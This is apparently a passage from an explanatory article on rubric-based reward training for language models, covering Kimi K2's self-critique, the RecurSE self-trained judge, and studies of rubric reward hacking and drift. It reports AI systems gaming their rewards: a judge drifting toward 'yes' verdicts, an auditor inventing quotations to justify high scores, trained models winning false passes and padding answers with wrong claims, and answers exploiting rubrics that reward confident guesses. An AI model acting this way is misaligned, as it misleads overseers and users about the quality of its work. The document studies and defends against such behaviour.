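| Gives the correct 24-hour maximum (1.0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contains no wrong figure (0.9) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Warns about other products (0.7) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Opens with the dose (0.3) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Advantage | 1.40 | 0.49 | −1.07 | −0.81 |

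Training makes Answer 2 more likely even though it lacks the warning, because its score is above the group average. The last check doesn't affect the advantages because all four answers meet it. A check that all four failed wouldn't affect them either, so training can't teach the model to mention the lower dose for people under 50 kg until at least one sampled answer mentions it.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked slightly better than the weighted mean. They used this version to compare sources of reward, training a small Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others:

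| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from one overall rating | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones only when the model had a reference answer. This agrees with the evidence that models draft good checks once an expert has decided what an answer needs. In a separate comparison, one generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

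GPT-4o-mini judged responses both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from habits that this judge overrates. GPQA-Diamond is a better test because its multiple-choice science questions have known answers. Rubric rewards beat a single overall rating by up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### A model that rewards its own answers

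Training can also use the model as its own judge. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes training with two kinds of reward. For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass tests, the reward depends on that result. For open-ended tasks such as writing, the reward comes from the model's judgment of its own answers, which the report calls a self-critique rubric reward.

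According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained K2 to judge answers using datasets of human and other preferences. A second copy of K2 then compared pairs of the model's answers against three rubrics, one of which covered the main behaviours Moonshot wanted. Comparing pairs largely removes the effect of how strict the judge is.

Training a model on rubric scores doesn't prevent the writer and the judge from sharing a blind spot. Moonshot guards against this by tying the judge to checkable tasks. Guo (2025) explains that the judge scores subjective qualities only after it has proved reliable on objective ones. This should help with correctness but may help less with style, since a judge that has learned to recognize faulty code may not recognize padding. K2's benchmark results reflect all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of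 self-critique.

### RecurSE: training the judge on its own audits

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, went further and trained the judge itself, using rewards that came entirely from the same model. The rubrics stay fixed throughout. Each training step has four parts:

1. The judge reads a conversation, an answer and the rubric. It writes out its reasoning and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, eight times over.
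2. A copy of the judge, the auditor, reads each evaluation in full and asks of every criterion whether the judge assessed it correctly.
3. The auditor's score becomes the reward, and the software updates the judge's weights.
4. The auditor receives the new weights, so the two are identical again.

The auditor reads the judge's reasoning, so a correct verdict reached through a bad argument can still lose reward. The software also rejects any evaluation containing the markers reserved for the auditor's score, because the judge could otherwise learn to write its own top mark into the text the auditor reads.

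In the first design, the auditor also answered "yes" or "no" for each criterion, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. This created a shortcut. Suppose an update makes the judge slightly more inclined to write "yes". The auditor has the same weights and uses the same format, so it becomes more inclined to write "yes" too, and each "yes" from the auditor adds to the reward. Liu and colleagues express this as

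S = aU + bB + ε

where S is the auditor's score, U the real quality of the reasoning, B the model's bias toward "yes", and ε noise. If b is above zero, the reward can grow through B alone.

They then had the auditor give one score from 0 to 4 for the whole evaluation. The table compares the two formats between training steps 10 and 100:

| Auditor's format | Judge's "yes" verdicts | Reward, 0 to 1 | Judge's accuracy |
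|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no per criterion | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

With the shared format, the reward rose by half but accuracy did not change. A developer watching only the reward would still have preferred this format. The rise in "yes" verdicts supports the proposed explanation, but the new format changed more than the words. Each level from 0 to 4 has a written definition that also covers the clarity of the judge's explanation, and this may account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the new format prevents every shortcut.

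### How much the three judges improved

Liu and colleagues trained three models. The first column of results comes from 100 prompts with especially hard criteria, for which people had verified the correct verdicts. The other benchmarks played no part in training:

| Judge | Human-verified set | HealthBench | RubricBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.8% → 73.7% | 82.5% → 85.9% | 76.0% → 79.1% | 73.1% → 74.7% |
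| Gemma-4-E4B | 55.9% → 61.1% | 82.8% → 86.5% | 74.9% → 76.6% | 73.1% → 74.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.1% → 77.0% | 85.5% → 86.6% | 78.6% → 80.6% | 74.9% → 76.4% |

The gains on the human-verified set are 12.9, 5.2 and 3.9 points. These are probably slightly too high, because the same 100 prompts were also used to choose which version of each judge to keep. The same 9B model starts at a higher accuracy in the comparison of formats, so accuracy may be calculated differently there. The gains of 0.9 to 3.7 points on the other benchmarks are better evidence of what the judges learned.

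Training Qwen3.6-27B on the improved 9B judge's choices between pairs of answers raised its scores on three benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Training it on the untrained judge's choices changed the same scores by between −1.9 and +0.6 points.

The auditor may not have to be a copy of the judge. With a frozen copy of the original model as auditor, the judge reached only 62.7% on the human-verified set. With a larger outside model, it reached 73.1%, almost the same as with the synchronized copy. With the outside model, the judge did much worse on HealthBench than with the synchronized copy (79.8% against 85.9%), but slightly better on RubricBench and on a test with news summaries.

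### When to stop

Training the 9B judge for too long undid much of the gain:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the human-verified hard criteria | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Auditor's average error, on the 0-to-4 scale | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Auditor's score exactly right | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on the full rubrics for the same 100 prompts | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench accuracy | 85.9% | 82.9% |
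| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The judge kept improving on the hard criteria, which resemble its training material, but the auditor got worse and most of the gain on HealthBench disappeared. On summaries, the judge's correlation fell below the 0.422 it had before training. Late in training, the auditor gave 3s and 4s to mediocre evaluations and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

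Liu and colleagues therefore monitor the judge and the auditor together, with the index

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

A is the judge's accuracy on the human-verified set. The target for each of the auditor's scores is 4 times the share of criteria that the judge assessed correctly, and e is the average distance between the scores and their targets, divided by 4. In the formula, e counts double because GRPO uses differences between scores. If two scores are each off by e on average, their difference can be off by as much as 2e.

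At step 130, e = 1.03/4 ≈ 0.26, and

V = (0.737 + 2 × 0.7425) / 3 ≈ 0.74

At step 200, accuracy (A) is higher at 0.759, but e rises to 0.33 and the index V falls to about 0.70. The earlier version therefore scores higher on the index, and it also did better on all four outside benchmarks. Choosing by accuracy alone would have kept the version from step 180, which beat the untrained judge on only two of the four.

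The published 95% interval for V at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the value at step 200. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would be more precise. The peak stayed at step 130 or 140 when the researchers left out a third of the prompts at a time. But the case for V over plain accuracy rests mainly on this one model, because for Gemma, selecting by either measure gives the same step.

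This decision still requires human labels. They are not used in the reward, but A and e can't be calculated without them. People checked about 250 verdicts on those 100 prompts, and their labels determined where self-training stopped.

### Full credit for half an answer

RecurSE trains a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead examined the effects of training the model that writes the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

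The researchers looked at criteria that, according to the training judge, the model's answer failed at one checkpoint and passed at the next. They counted a new pass as wrong if all three checking models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong passes rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

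The difference also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their experiments, which is another reason to read their HealthBench gains cautiously.

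Across 53,447 wrong passes, the judges made three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Share | Example from the dose question |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion earns full credit | 36.0% | The criterion requires the daily maximum and a warning about cold remedies, and the answer gives only the maximum |
| The judge reads in something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | "Follow the packet" passes for the daily maximum |
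| Something related but less precise passes | 29.4% | "Be careful with other medicines" passes for the warning about paracetamol in cold remedies |

The grading prompt included an instruction to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part. Judges still passed answers that met only some parts, so splitting such criteria is probably safer than adding instructions. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with almost the same proportion of each type.

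Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the software calculates how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. It tracked the checking models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training even though the reward kept rising. But the gap measures only how fully the model has absorbed the rubric, so a model that has absorbed a bad rubric would also have a small gap.

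### Complete answers that are worse

A good judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 suggest why:

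| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on whether a claim was true or an unwanted feature was absent. The trained model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and models rather than people judged the answers, but one would expect this pattern from such a rubric. For example, a paracetamol rubric made up only of required warnings would reward an answer for adding ten more sentences about medicines and would not penalize it if one of them was wrong.

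Developers have tried to limit this during and before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. To check whether the reward is still valid, it has a stronger judge from another model family rescore the answers every 20 steps and counts the criteria that only the training judge passes. Random omission makes it harder for the model to fit its answers to one list, but it can't add criteria that the list lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training starts.

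Asgari and colleagues warn that when a model repairs a rubric, the rubric can take on the preferences of that model's family. A model from the same family would then earn rewards for answers that suit those preferences, even if the judge made no mistakes. They didn't train a model to test this, but their revised security rubrics contain unrequested advice on remedies, which shows how the problem could begin.

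### Rubrics that reward a confident guess

When a question can't be answered from the available evidence, a good reply has to say so. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics allow for such replies. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using only the supplied documents. The documents reported no prevention trials, so no probability could be derived from them.

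Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trials existed, and 15 points for not expressing uncertainty. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents contained no such figure scored 36. A lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect, so training on this rubric would teach the model to treat a probability as zero when evidence is missing.

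Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks of this kind. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not, and a smaller Claude model scored it alongside an honest answer. The rubric failed if the first answer went beyond the evidence and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

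The rates depend heavily on which verifier decides whether an answer goes beyond the evidence. Qin and colleagues rechecked one model's rubrics on 45 of the hardest tasks with three versions of the verifier. The answers and scores stayed the same, but the failure rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the version. The 8 to 26% range is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The answers also came from a model that could read the rubric and was trying to exploit it. A model in training doesn't see the rubric, though it may reach the same kind of answer by trial and error.

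None of 45 rubrics failed when they followed a list of what the evidence did and didn't support, so good rubrics are possible for these tasks. Adding only general safety guidance to the rubric writer's prompt did not solve the problem. For a question such as "Exactly how many tablets will damage my liver?", someone has to check whether the NHS page contains the figure before a rubric demands one.

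### Measuring drift during training

A criterion can also change in effect during training while its text stays the same. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this semantic drift. To measure it, a developer keeps a fixed set of answers, has the judge score them on a criterion at the start and again at training step t, and calculates

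drift = 1 − correlation between the later and the initial scores

A value of 0 means that the scores still rise and fall together. But correlation can't detect a uniform change in severity, as three answers are enough to show:

| Scores | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Later, one point harsher | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
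| Later, two answers swapped | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the second row, only one answer, rather than two, reaches a pass mark of 4, yet the measured drift is zero. A developer therefore has to track the average as well.

A uniform shift in scores, such as an extra point for every answer, is harmless to GRPO because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The shift can still move the reward curve when the answers haven't changed.

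Shan and Shao name three causes of semantic drift: the answers change as the model improves, the model learns to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, or the judge itself changes. Their measure can detect only the third, because it rescores a fixed set of answers. In the weak-judge experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge never changed, so Shan and Shao's measure would have stayed near zero while the share of wrong passes climbed to 65%.

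Shan and Shao suggest raising an alarm when the correlation drops a set amount below its first measured value, and anchoring the scores to a frozen judge or to human labels. They present the measure as a proposal that still needs testing on real training runs.
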